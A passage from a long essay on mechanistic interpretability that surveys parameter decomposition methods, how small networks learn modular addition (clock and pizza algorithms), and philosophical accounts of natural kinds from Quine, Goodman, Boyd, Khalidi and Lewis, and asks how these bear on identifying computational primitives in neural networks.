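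*Parameter decomposition* looks for mechanisms in the weights directly. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from the idea that a network doesn't need all its mechanisms for every input. For example, it shouldn't need its knowledge that the sky is blue to add two numbers. They treat the weights as one long list of numbers and try to write it as a sum of other lists of the same length, called *components*. The components have to meet three conditions:

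- **Faithfulness:** they add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few of them as possible on any input.
- **Simplicity:** each uses as little computational machinery as possible.

These conditions come from the principle that the best description is the shortest one, so the components are meant to be primitives in the sense of smallest units in a short description. The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), has a loss for each condition:

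L_faithfulness = mean squared error between θ and Σ P_c

L_minimality = D(f(x, θ), f(x, κ(x)))

L_simplicity = Σ |λ|ᵖ

Here θ is the original list of weights and the P_c are the components. For each input x, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then sums the *k* components that contribute most to get the weights κ(x), and D measures how far the output with these weights is from the original output. The λ are the singular values of the active components' weight matrices. The *rank* of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values, and a rank-one matrix reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction. With *p* between 0 and 1, the penalty favours low rank.

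APD needs a lot of memory, because each component is as large as the whole network. Researchers also have to choose *k* in advance, and gradients can be poor estimates of a component's effect. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address all three problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads along V_c and writes along U_c. Small auxiliary networks predict each subcomponent's *causal importance* g, a number from 0 to 1, for each input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

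m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0.95, it can lose at most 5 percent, and if g is 0, it can lose any amount. The full loss is

L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_reconstruction + β₂L_layerwise + β₃Σgᵖ

The reconstruction loss penalises changes in the output when SPD masks all layers at once, and the layerwise loss penalises changes in the output when SPD masks one layer at a time. The last term pushes the importance values towards zero.

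SPD uses random masks because removing all the unneeded parts together can fail to reveal a misleading decomposition. Suppose a network multiplies a number by a weight of 2, whether the input is about dogs or cats. A misleading decomposition might split this weight into 2 for dogs, 2 for cats and a leftover of −2, which add up to 2. On an input about dogs, the "dog" part alone gives the right result, so removing the other two together doesn't change the output. But removing only the leftover gives a weight of 2 + 2 = 4, and removing only the "cat" part gives 2 − 2 = 0. Random masks also test these partial removals, so a single weight of 2 scores better under SPD. A decomposition that assigns a separate part to each training example fails for the same reason.

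### What the toy models show

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small trained networks whose mechanisms they thought they could work out. One network compresses five properties into a layer of two units and is trained to reconstruct them. Its weight matrix has one column for each property, and the network uses each column only when its property is present. Of SPD's 20 subcomponents, five matched the columns almost perfectly in direction and length, and the rest shrank to almost nothing. APD had found the same columns but made them about 10 percent too short.

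In a harder version, the researchers inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged. SPD used two further subcomponents for this matrix, while APD failed to find the known mechanisms. Many pairs of rank-one matrices add up to the identity matrix, and no pair is preferred, so the two subcomponents are best regarded as a single two-dimensional mechanism. Grouping them is a later step, after SPD.

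A third network has 100 inputs but only 50 hidden units, and for each input x it approximates x + ReLU(x). SPD split the weights leading into the hidden layer into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, each spread over several units. It split the weights leading out of the layer into 50 subcomponents that were active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as one mechanism of rank 50. The APD study had concluded that the outgoing weights contained a separate mechanism for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues think this was an error caused by a bad choice of *k*.

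Their argument is fairly strong, since SPD reproduced the original computation more closely. But they did not know the right answer for the outgoing weights beforehand, so they could not test SPD against it. SPD also produces roughly 100 parts there if β₃ is too high, but the importance values then fall well below 1 and the reconstruction gets worse, which gives researchers some warning.

### Decomposing a small language model

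In 2026 the same research programme extended its work to a complete language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, leaving out its embedding matrices. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses both random masks and masks chosen to damage the output as much as possible.

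VPD also penalises subcomponents that matter often, because one rank-one matrix can contain two mechanisms, for instance by doing one job when its reading is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative. With importance values of 0 or 1, a subcomponent that matters at *n* positions in the text adds *n* log₂(1 + *n*) to the penalty, before averaging. One that matters at seven positions adds 7 × log₂ 8 = 21, whereas two that matter at three and four of those positions respectively add only about 15 in total. The researchers still saw signs that some subcomponents combined two unrelated jobs.

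The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. Many had recognisable roles. For example, an attention head computes how much weight to give each position by comparing a *query* from the current position with *keys* from that position and earlier ones. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together made several heads attend to recent words. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing most others changed it very little. The mechanism therefore spanned several heads, although researchers often treat individual heads as the natural units.

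VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, used more latents as their dictionaries grew.

Editing the model tested more directly what a subcomponent does. The researchers picked one that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed the direction it writes to, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better, and the researchers say they chose an easy case. Still, they predictably changed an operation by hand, which takes more than overwriting one activation.

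The decomposition falls short by its own standard of faithfulness. If we keep only the subcomponents that matter on each input, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 percent of its training. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the output was still somewhat close to the original model's, but after 160 steps the two bore little relation to each other. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since an adversary could exploit random interference from parts that the network isn't using. They don't know how much robustness to require, so it is hard to tell when a decomposition has failed.

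They also lack a general measure of simplicity. Rank and frequency are only proxies, and a short description of the weights in use may not be a short description of the computation. So this work gives us good candidates for primitives in a language model, but no independent answer to check them against. Researchers can still claim primitives with much confidence only in the toy networks. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but a model of 67 million weights is far too small to show that.

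### Reading latents from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applies a less ambitious method to larger models. It keeps the latents of existing SAEs and uses the language model's weights to work out what each latent does. The SAE's encoder gives the direction that a latent reads, and comparing that direction with the model's input embeddings shows which words should activate the latent. The decoder gives the direction that the latent writes, and comparing that direction with the model's output weights shows which next words the latent should make more likely.

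Liu and Deng studied two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a latent as *semantic* if the words it was most closely tied to were similar in spelling and embedding, and if it strongly singled out a few words. In Llama, early latents mostly responded to input words, while late ones mostly promoted output words. The exact share of semantic latents means little because Liu and Deng set the thresholds by inspection, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they varied those thresholds.

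They then removed latents to test the predictions. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs in Gemma 2 9B and Llama, depending on the layer, removing a semantic latent changed the score of its predicted word more than removing a non-semantic latent of the same size did. The method would have failed if there had been no difference. In the last layers, though, the result is partly guaranteed, because adding a direction that matches a word's output weights almost has to raise that word's score.

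The results on attention are less predictable from the definition. Liu and Deng used the weights to find latents that should strongly affect the next layer's queries or keys. Removing these latents typically changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as removing similar latents did. In the Gemma models, non-semantic latents tended to take part in attention more strongly than semantic ones. This supports the worry that a catalogue of meanings would miss some of what the network does, although a latent can have a meaning that no short list of words captures.

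None of this shows that the latents are primitives. We can run the same calculations for any direction, including one that mixes "blue" and "cube", and that direction may also have a predictable effect. With this method we can learn what a chosen direction does, but not whether the network uses it as a unit.

### Training networks with sparse weights

Another option is to train a network to be easier to decompose. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread one operation over many units.

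One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Each part has a role that we can state and test. The approach only works if sparse networks need smaller circuits than ordinary networks do for the same tasks, and their circuits were much smaller.

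Sparse training takes a lot of compute, and the resulting networks are far smaller and less capable than current language models. We also can't directly infer from them which primitives an ordinary network uses, because a sparse network may learn a different algorithm for the same task. Gao and colleagues have begun to train sparse networks whose activations translate into those of an existing dense one. As with alignment maps, the value of that work depends on how flexible the translation is.

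## Networks trained on modular addition

To add two numbers modulo 7, we add them as usual and subtract 7 if the result is 7 or more, so 3 + 5 is 1. Small networks can learn modular addition perfectly, and people have spent years working out how they do it. Researchers usually train a one-layer transformer with a prime modulus such as 59 or 113. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in its input indicates that 4 comes after 3.

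### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used the modulus 113 and trained their network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, but it learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. (Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.) Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. With modulus 7, the steps for 3 + 5 would be:

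1. The embedding turns each number *a* into the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2π/7. So 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97).
2. The attention layer and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) compute cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb. The result is (0.62, 0.78), which is the point for 1.
3. The output weights give each possible answer *c* the score cos w(a + b − c). This takes only a weighted sum of the two numbers from step 2.

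The score for *c* is therefore cos(2π(8 − c)/7). It is 1 for the right answer, 1, and about 0.62 for its neighbours, 0 and 2. That is a narrow lead, and with a modulus of 113 it would be far narrower. The network widens it by using several circles at once, each with its own *frequency* k, so that w = 2πk/7:

| Frequency | c = 1 | c = 0 or 2 | c = 3 or 6 | c = 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
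| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The network with modulus 113 used five of its 56 possible frequencies. For each of the five, Nanda and colleagues found two directions in the MLP's activations. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variation in the readings.

They also had causal evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else improved them. Confining the MLP's activations to the ten directions halved the loss (the measure of error used in training). Removing those directions made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

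### Three accounts of the middle layer

This left a gap in step 2, because the formulas multiply numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*, and a ReLU unit can't multiply two inputs. Nanda and colleagues ran the network on every pair and showed that formulas containing such products fitted most of the MLP's units. Replacing 433 of the 512 units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent. This was good evidence about what the layer computes, but it did not explain how.

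A later hypothesis, suggested by work on other small networks, was that the layer multiplies by taking squares, using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. A few ReLU units can approximate a square with straight segments. For networks whose units square their inputs exactly, an exact solution is known, and *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) says that trained networks of this kind learn it. Others doubt that anyone has shown this, because the published evidence is mainly that each unit's weights follow a single frequency.

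Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) raise the doubt in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, which gives a third account for networks with ReLU units. They studied transformers with constant attention, which always give *a* and *b* equal weight. The MLP in such a network receives only the average of the two embeddings, so none of its units can take the input x − y that the hypothesis about squares requires.

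The average of the points for 3 and 5 lies inside the circle, 0.62 from the centre, in the direction of 4. Doubling its angle gives the direction of 8, which is 1 modulo 7. The MLP in these networks therefore has to double an angle.

Yip and colleagues looked for the method in the weights. Let s be the angle halfway between the two inputs, w(a + b)/2, and let t be the angle of a possible answer, wc. Each unit has a phase φ. Apart from a factor for the length of the average, its activation is ReLU(cos(s + φ)), and its weight to the answer is proportional to cos(t + 2φ). The phase on the output side was almost exactly twice the phase on the input side, and the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the units' contributions therefore approximates an integral over all phases:

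∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t), for φ from −π to π

To see why, let u = s + φ. The ReLU outputs zero except where u lies between −π/2 and π/2. There, the product of the two cosines equals ½ cos(u − (2s − t)) + ½ cos(3u − (2s − t)). The first term integrates to cos(2s − t) and the second to −⅓ cos(2s − t). Since 2s − t is w(a + b − c), the total is two-thirds of the score in step 3.

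Each unit acts as one rectangle under the curve, and a few rectangles approximate the integral closely. For example, when five units with phases 72 degrees apart add 3 and 5, the sum over the units is 0.67 for the answer 1, 0.43 for 0 and 0.40 for 2. The exact integral gives 0.67, 0.42 and 0.42. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the error was 3 to 5 percent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency.

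The doubled phases alone do not rule out every account based on squares, because squaring a cosine also doubles its angle. But the integral works with ReLU units directly, without first combining several of them into a square. The middle layer of the original network, with modulus 113, may use a different method, because that network had ordinary attention and its MLP did not have to work from an average.

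### Bounds as a test of understanding

Yip and colleagues also applied a test that Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024, which is stricter than checking for a good fit. Running an MLP layer on every input and listing the results gives a correct description of it, but Yip and colleagues call this a null interpretation because it involves no understanding of how the layer works. If we understand the layer, we should be able to examine its weights and guarantee something about its behaviour on all inputs, with much less computation than running it on each one.

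The slope of the curve being integrated is never more than 2, so within a rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the unit's phase. Adding up these possible errors gives a bound that holds for every pair of inputs and requires only the units' phases and the rectangles' widths. After allowing for phases that are not exactly doubled, Yip and colleagues could guarantee errors of at most 48 to 70 percent of the integral's size. An explanation that always predicted zero would have an error of 100 percent, so the guarantee is weak but informative.

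The gap between the guaranteed 48 to 70 percent and the actual 3 to 5 percent roughly measures what the account leaves out. For example, errors from regions with too many rectangles partly cancel errors from regions with too few, and Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to calculate how much they cancel. The bound also omits some small terms and covers only part of the ReLU's effect, so it doesn't guarantee the network's answers.

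The same analysis was repeated on 150 more networks with different random starting weights and training pairs. In 100 of the 151 networks, each unit's input and output sides had the same main frequency. In those 100, the integral was accurate to within 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies. The account therefore describes most of these networks, but it doesn't follow from the architecture alone.

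### The clock and the pizza

The networks that average their inputs came from an earlier paper, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which compared transformers with ordinary and constant attention on addition modulo 59. It called the method of adding angles the *clock*. It called the method of averaging points the *pizza*, because the average lies inside the circle and the network has to determine which slice it is in. The clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units.

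Both methods give the right answers, but their scores differ:

clock: cos w(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the average's distance from the centre. Modulo 7, it is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 0 + 3. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 is exactly opposite 7, and 2 is exactly opposite 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so a single circle can't distinguish them, even though their sums are 8 and 10. With a prime modulus above 2, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores.

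Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two methods apart:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

*Distance irrelevance* is low if the right answer's score depends mainly on a − b, as in the pizza. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether small changes to the embeddings of a and b have the same effect on a score. A network that averages its inputs will have high gradient symmetricity almost by design, so a high value mostly confirms that the network isn't using a clock.

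The third measurement comes from an intervention that kept only one circle in the embeddings. The accuracy of the network with constant attention fell to zero for certain values of a − b, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. With one circle kept, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the first network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75 percent.

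Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions and found a fairly sharp transition from the pizza to the clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher share. Some networks near the transition may use both methods, each on different circles. Many others fit neither description, since only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers met the paper's criterion for circular embeddings.

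The complete scores can also make a pizza network look like a clock. In the main pizza network that Yip and colleagues studied, the *clock* formula fitted these scores better, explaining 98 percent of the variation against 86 percent for the pizza formula. This happened because most units also responded, more weakly, at twice their main frequency. This weaker response helps the right answer most when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite, where the pizza is weakest. Keeping only one circle would remove the doubled frequency, which may be why Zhong and colleagues saw such a clear pizza pattern when they did so.

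### One algorithm at a more abstract level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers (a *coset*), and 10 is the only number in both sets.

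A prime modulus can't be split this way, but circles with different frequencies can do something similar. Modulo 7, the circle with frequency 1 has the numbers in their usual order, so a unit that responds most to the answer 1 also responds to 0 and 2. On the circle with frequency 2, the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and the corresponding unit responds to 4, 1 and 5. Only 1 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets *approximate cosets* and the algorithm the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

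The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For the modulus 59, the theorem implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50 percent chance of putting the right answer's score more than 0.4 above every other score. In trained clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically. With the modulus 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn the frequencies that correspond to those cosets. In plain MLPs with up to four layers, replacing every unit with a sum of simple waves left the accuracy at 100 percent. Transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer.

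These are substantial findings about what the networks have in common. The theorem that first-layer units respond only to approximate cosets adds less than it seems to, because any unit whose response is a single wave meets the definition of responding to an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this, so they spend most of the paper showing that the units do respond in waves.

Other researchers have proposed different descriptions of what these networks share. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesizes that they all compute one map, from pairs of points on a circle to a single point, through different intermediate steps. But any network that starts with circular embeddings and ends with the point for the sum must compute that map, so sharing it means little more than computing the same function. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*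 (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among waves whose phases are aligned. It also explains how each unit comes to have one frequency. Several frequencies compete during training, and which one wins depends on their initial strengths and phases.

### Facts and levels of description

Suppose a clock network and a pizza network both add perfectly modulo 59. If we record only their answers, they have the same extensional structure, a list of 3,481 input pairs and their sums. If we record their scores instead, the lists generally differ. Their middle-layer activations also generally differ, although both networks start by representing the input numbers as points on circles.

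The two networks share some of their causal structure, but not all of it. Both depend on a few frequencies, and a causal model with one variable for the sum on each circle should predict most of their answers. But if we remove all but one of a pizza network's circles, that model can't predict which pairs the network will get wrong, because those errors depend on the distance between *a* and *b*.

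The answer about primitives depends most on the description. The primitive could be multiplication for the clock and angle-doubling for the pizza, or membership of an approximate coset for both. Yip and colleagues break angle-doubling down further, into rectangles under a curve. The choice of variables can also determine whether we see a simple algorithm. Networks trained on modular *multiplication* seemed to use every frequency until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them using exponents. For example, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵ modulo 7, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents. The exponents wrap around at 6, so 1 + 5 is 0, and the product is 3⁰, or 1. In terms of exponents, the networks used only a few frequencies, and their algorithm was again addition.

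Finding the structure of an algorithm in the weights also doesn't show that the network can carry it out. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied plain MLPs trained with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40 percent of answers right. Their weights still had the phases that the task requires. The researchers built idealised networks from those phases, adding the clean waves that made the algorithm work, and these networks got 95.8 percent right.

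The dispute over clocks and pizzas is therefore mostly about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a graph search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. On that view, two networks can share an algorithm but carry it out differently, which is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' measurements. The abstract description is better for predicting how many frequencies a network will use with a new modulus, while the distinction between clock and pizza is better for predicting its errors after damage. But the claim that the abstract algorithm is universal is a factual one, and the networks without circular embeddings would be a good test of it.

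## Natural kinds and the categories that support prediction

People can agree about every weight in a clock network and a pizza network and still disagree about whether the two use the same algorithm, because they disagree about how to classify them. Philosophers have long asked which categories reflect divisions in the world and which only suit the people who use them. A category that reflects a real division is a *natural kind*. Gold seems to be a natural kind that people discovered, while "things owned by Fred" is a category that somebody made up. The difference matters for prediction. If we melt one sample of gold, we learn the melting point of the others, but if we weigh one of Fred's possessions, we learn nothing about the rest.

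### Kinds as groups of similar things

The obvious proposal is that the members of a kind resemble one another. In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) thought that people and animals are born with a sense of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without this sense it could never form a habit, since every new situation would be equally like the old one. Quine thought that natural selection had made our inborn standards of similarity fairly reliable, and that science gradually replaces them with standards based on theory. For example, a marsupial mouse looks like an ordinary mouse, but by zoological standards it is more like a kangaroo.

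Nelson Goodman thought similarity was no help at all, and called it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" (quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity*, 2010). Any two things are alike in some respect. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and both weigh less than 10,001. Calling two things similar therefore tells us nothing until we name the respect. Once we have named it, the word "similar" adds nothing, since we can just say that two things are both red instead of similar in being red.

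One reply is to list the respects and give each a weight. The psychologist Amos Tversky measured the similarity of two objects by adding up the weights of the features they share and subtracting the weights of those that only one has. This makes similarity precise, but as Evolving Thoughts points out, the result depends entirely on the features and weights we put in. In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists tried to classify organisms without using theory, by computing distances between them, and found that different choices of variables produced different groups. They also had to choose how similar two organisms must be to count as the same type. Bacteriologists tended to require 70 percent, while other biologists required 90, 95 or even 99. Paulo and Belrose faced the same choice when they decided how closely the latents of two sparse autoencoders must match to count as shared.

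Satosi Watanabe stated the problem precisely in 1969 with the *ugly duckling theorem*. If there are n objects and any group of them counts as a class, there are 2ⁿ classes, because each object is either in a class or not. A class that contains two particular objects can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² classes. If we measure similarity by counting shared classes, a duckling is therefore as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

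The four eggs and cubes form 16 possible classes, and every pair of objects shares four of them. The red egg and the red cube share the class of just those two, the two classes that add one blue object, and the class of all four. The red egg and the blue cube also share four classes. Both objects in any pair are absent from another four, so any two objects agree on eight of the 16.

A linear probe can pick out all 16 classes from the code with one unit per object, but from the two-variable code it misses the two classes that pair objects differing in both colour and shape. Of the remaining 14 classes, eight include both the red egg and the red cube or exclude both, while six do so for the red egg and the blue cube. So some pairs of objects count as more similar than others once we have a reason to ignore some of the classes.

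Watanabe's point was that logic alone doesn't provide weights for the classes, so he would have agreed with the natural objection to his theorem that nobody would weight them all equally. For a network, we can get some of these weights from how it works. Later layers begin by computing weighted sums, so we have reason to favour classes that a weighted sum can separate. But this reason depends on knowing how the network uses its activations, and similarity was supposed to identify kinds without that knowledge.

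### Green and grue

A good record of prediction isn't enough to choose classes by, as a puzzle that Goodman published in 1955 shows. An object is *grue* if it is green and first examined before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. If every emerald examined so far is green, then every one of them is also grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

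Suppose there are ten emeralds, each of them green or blue, and we have examined seven and found them all green. The other three can be coloured in 2³ = 8 ways, all of which fit what we have seen. The next emerald is green in four of these and blue in the other four. If we give each possibility equal weight, as in the ugly duckling theorem, past observations don't help us predict the next one. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) presents a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

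Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since "green" can also be defined in a way that mentions one. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", which swaps green and blue in the definition of "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define a green object as one that is grue if it is first examined before the date, and bleen otherwise.

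Features have the same symmetry. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) remarks that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, whereas cat + car and cat − car seem to be mixtures of features. But if we call the sum p and the difference m, then cat = (p + m)/2 and car = (p − m)/2, so algebraically each pair is a mixture of the other.

A predicate is *projectible* if we can reasonably extend it from observed cases to new ones, as we can with "green". Quine used the idea to solve another puzzle. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is an instance of the second statement, so it seems that looking at leaves could support a law about ravens. Quine answered that a predicate can be projectible when its opposite isn't. "Raven" and "black" are projectible, but "non-black" and "non-raven" are not, so the leaf doesn't support the law.

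Goodman's own explanation was that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", because people have used "green" in many successful predictions and have never used "grue" in any. The best objection is that this makes projectibility depend on our habits of speech, and it is hard to see why those should have any bearing on the colour of unexamined emeralds. Boyd (1991) gives a better account in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, arguing that we judge a hypothesis projectible when it fits our best-supported background theories, and that we revise these judgments when the theories change. On this view, we reject "grue" because nothing we know about the chemistry of emeralds connects their colour with when someone first examines them. This doesn't solve the general problem of induction, since we also needed induction to learn the chemistry, but it explains why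 scientists can change their minds about which categories to trust.

### Clusters of properties and their causes

Boyd traces the problem to John Locke, who held that nature makes things similar and different, but that we divide them into kinds. Locke also supposed that the visible properties of a substance depend on the structure of its tiny parts. If we draw the boundaries of "gold" arbitrarily, we have no reason to expect the next sample to share that hidden structure, and so no reason to expect it to behave like the last one. Since we can predict how gold will behave, our category must correspond to something in its structure. Boyd concludes that categories are useful for prediction and explanation only if we fit them to the causal structure of the world.

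Boyd doesn't require a kind to have a strict definition. The members of a biological species tend to share anatomy, physiology and behaviour, partly because they interbreed, but an individual can lack some of these properties and still belong. Boyd calls such a category a *homeostatic property cluster*, meaning a group of properties that often occur together, along with the mechanisms that make them do so. Some populations fall between two species, and he thinks a definition that left no room for them would be misleading, because new species evolve through such intermediates. Other categories are partly conventional. Someone who studies marriage in New York can explain a good deal with the legal requirement of consent, but very little with the rules about which clergy may perform the ceremony.

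Ian Hacking objected that when properties merely tend to go together, people decide that the properties form a family. Boyd replied that common causes unite many clusters, whatever people decide. Hacking also pointed out that people change in response to how others classify them. Boyd accepted this, but said that our classifications affect the world only through ordinary causes, such as what people do after being classified.

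A more damaging objection is that some of the best examples of natural kinds don't fit. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, notes that no mechanism keeps the properties of gold in balance. He proposes instead that a kind has *core* properties that cause its other properties. The core of gold is its atomic number, 79, and a mass number from the narrow range in which the nucleus is stable. These produce further properties of the atom, such as its radius. When many such atoms combine under the right conditions, they produce the colour, density and melting point of the metal. We can predict the melting point from a particular shade of yellow, lustre and malleability, or predict those properties from the melting point, but neither explains the other because they are effects of the same core.

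Khalidi represents a kind as a node in a network of causes, with arrows from the core properties to their effects. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while other interventions held everything else fixed. Natural kinds are highly connected nodes, from which many arrows lead directly or indirectly to other properties. How natural a kind is depends on how many properties go together and how strictly they do so. An electron has few properties beyond its charge, mass and spin, but they go together very strictly. A tiger has many more properties, but with more exceptions. "Dirt" does badly in both respects, because the only thing dirt has in common is that it is unwanted.

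Properties can be perfectly correlated without defining a natural kind. Khalidi imagines a factory that makes identical widgets from a blueprint, each 10 centimetres long and weighing 1 kilogram. We can infer a widget's length from the fact that it is a widget, but only because we use the blueprint to decide what counts as a widget. The properties on the blueprint don't cause one another, and together they have few other effects.

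One objection to the causal account is that, as far as anyone knows, nothing causes an electron's charge, mass and spin to occur together. Khalidi accepts that this may be a brute fact, but he sees no reason to expect such facts beyond the most fundamental entities. I think a more serious difficulty is that the causal arrows depend on which variables we choose, as they did in the two equality circuits. Khalidi defines direct causes relative to a level of analysis, so he could say that one set of variables suits the level better, but then we need to know what makes it better before we can use the arrows to identify the kinds.

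Khalidi's *Cognitive Kinds* applies the account to the mind. He argues that a psychological category can be real even if it doesn't match any one structure in the brain, because the properties at its core may be functional or relational. Human interests determine which causes we study, but they don't usually create those causes. He also accepts that kinds can be made by people, and mentions synthetic chemicals, genetically engineered organisms and AI systems. So we can't rule out real kinds inside a network just because people built it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly describes the field as a natural science whose objects are artificial and mathematical.

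### A basic vocabulary for the world

If we need good variables before we can look for causes, we might hope that some are objectively better than others. Lewis (1983) defends a view of this kind in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. He begins by using "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous, so that properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, which is Goodman's complaint about similarity.

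Lewis therefore singles out an elite minority of properties, the *perfectly natural* ones, which make things resemble one another and give them their causal powers. He takes the idea from David Armstrong's theory of *universals*, according to which there are roughly just enough universals to describe the world completely. Lewis compares a list of these universals to the primitive vocabulary of a language in which one could say everything. The list would not include "not golden", "golden or wooden" or "grue".

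Other properties are natural to some degree. There may be no single universal for being metallic, but every metallic thing has some universal from a close-knit family. In a later book, Lewis linked a property's degree of naturalness to how simply we can define it in terms of the perfectly natural ones. "Green" is probably not perfectly natural, since he doubted that the colours are universals, but it is much more natural than "grue". This answers both of Goodman's points. The natural properties are the respects in which similarity matters, and "green" is objectively more natural than "grue" even though their definitions may mirror each other.

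The usual objection is that Lewis doesn't say what naturalness is. He allows that we might have to accept as a basic fact that some classes are natural. The distinction between natural and other classes could be defended by its usefulness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis’s Metaphysics*, he uses it in his accounts of laws, causation, events and the content of thoughts, among other things. But *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes ways to modify these accounts so that none of them needs perfectly natural properties. If the proposals succeed, the distinction's usefulness is no longer a strong reason to believe in it. A defender could reply that accepting one unexplained distinction is better than repairing each account separately.

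There may also be no basic vocabulary to find. Lewis notes that if the world is infinitely complex, it might be impossible to cut the universals down to a minimal list. Armstrong allowed some redundant universals for that reason.

### Kinds and the three notions of structure

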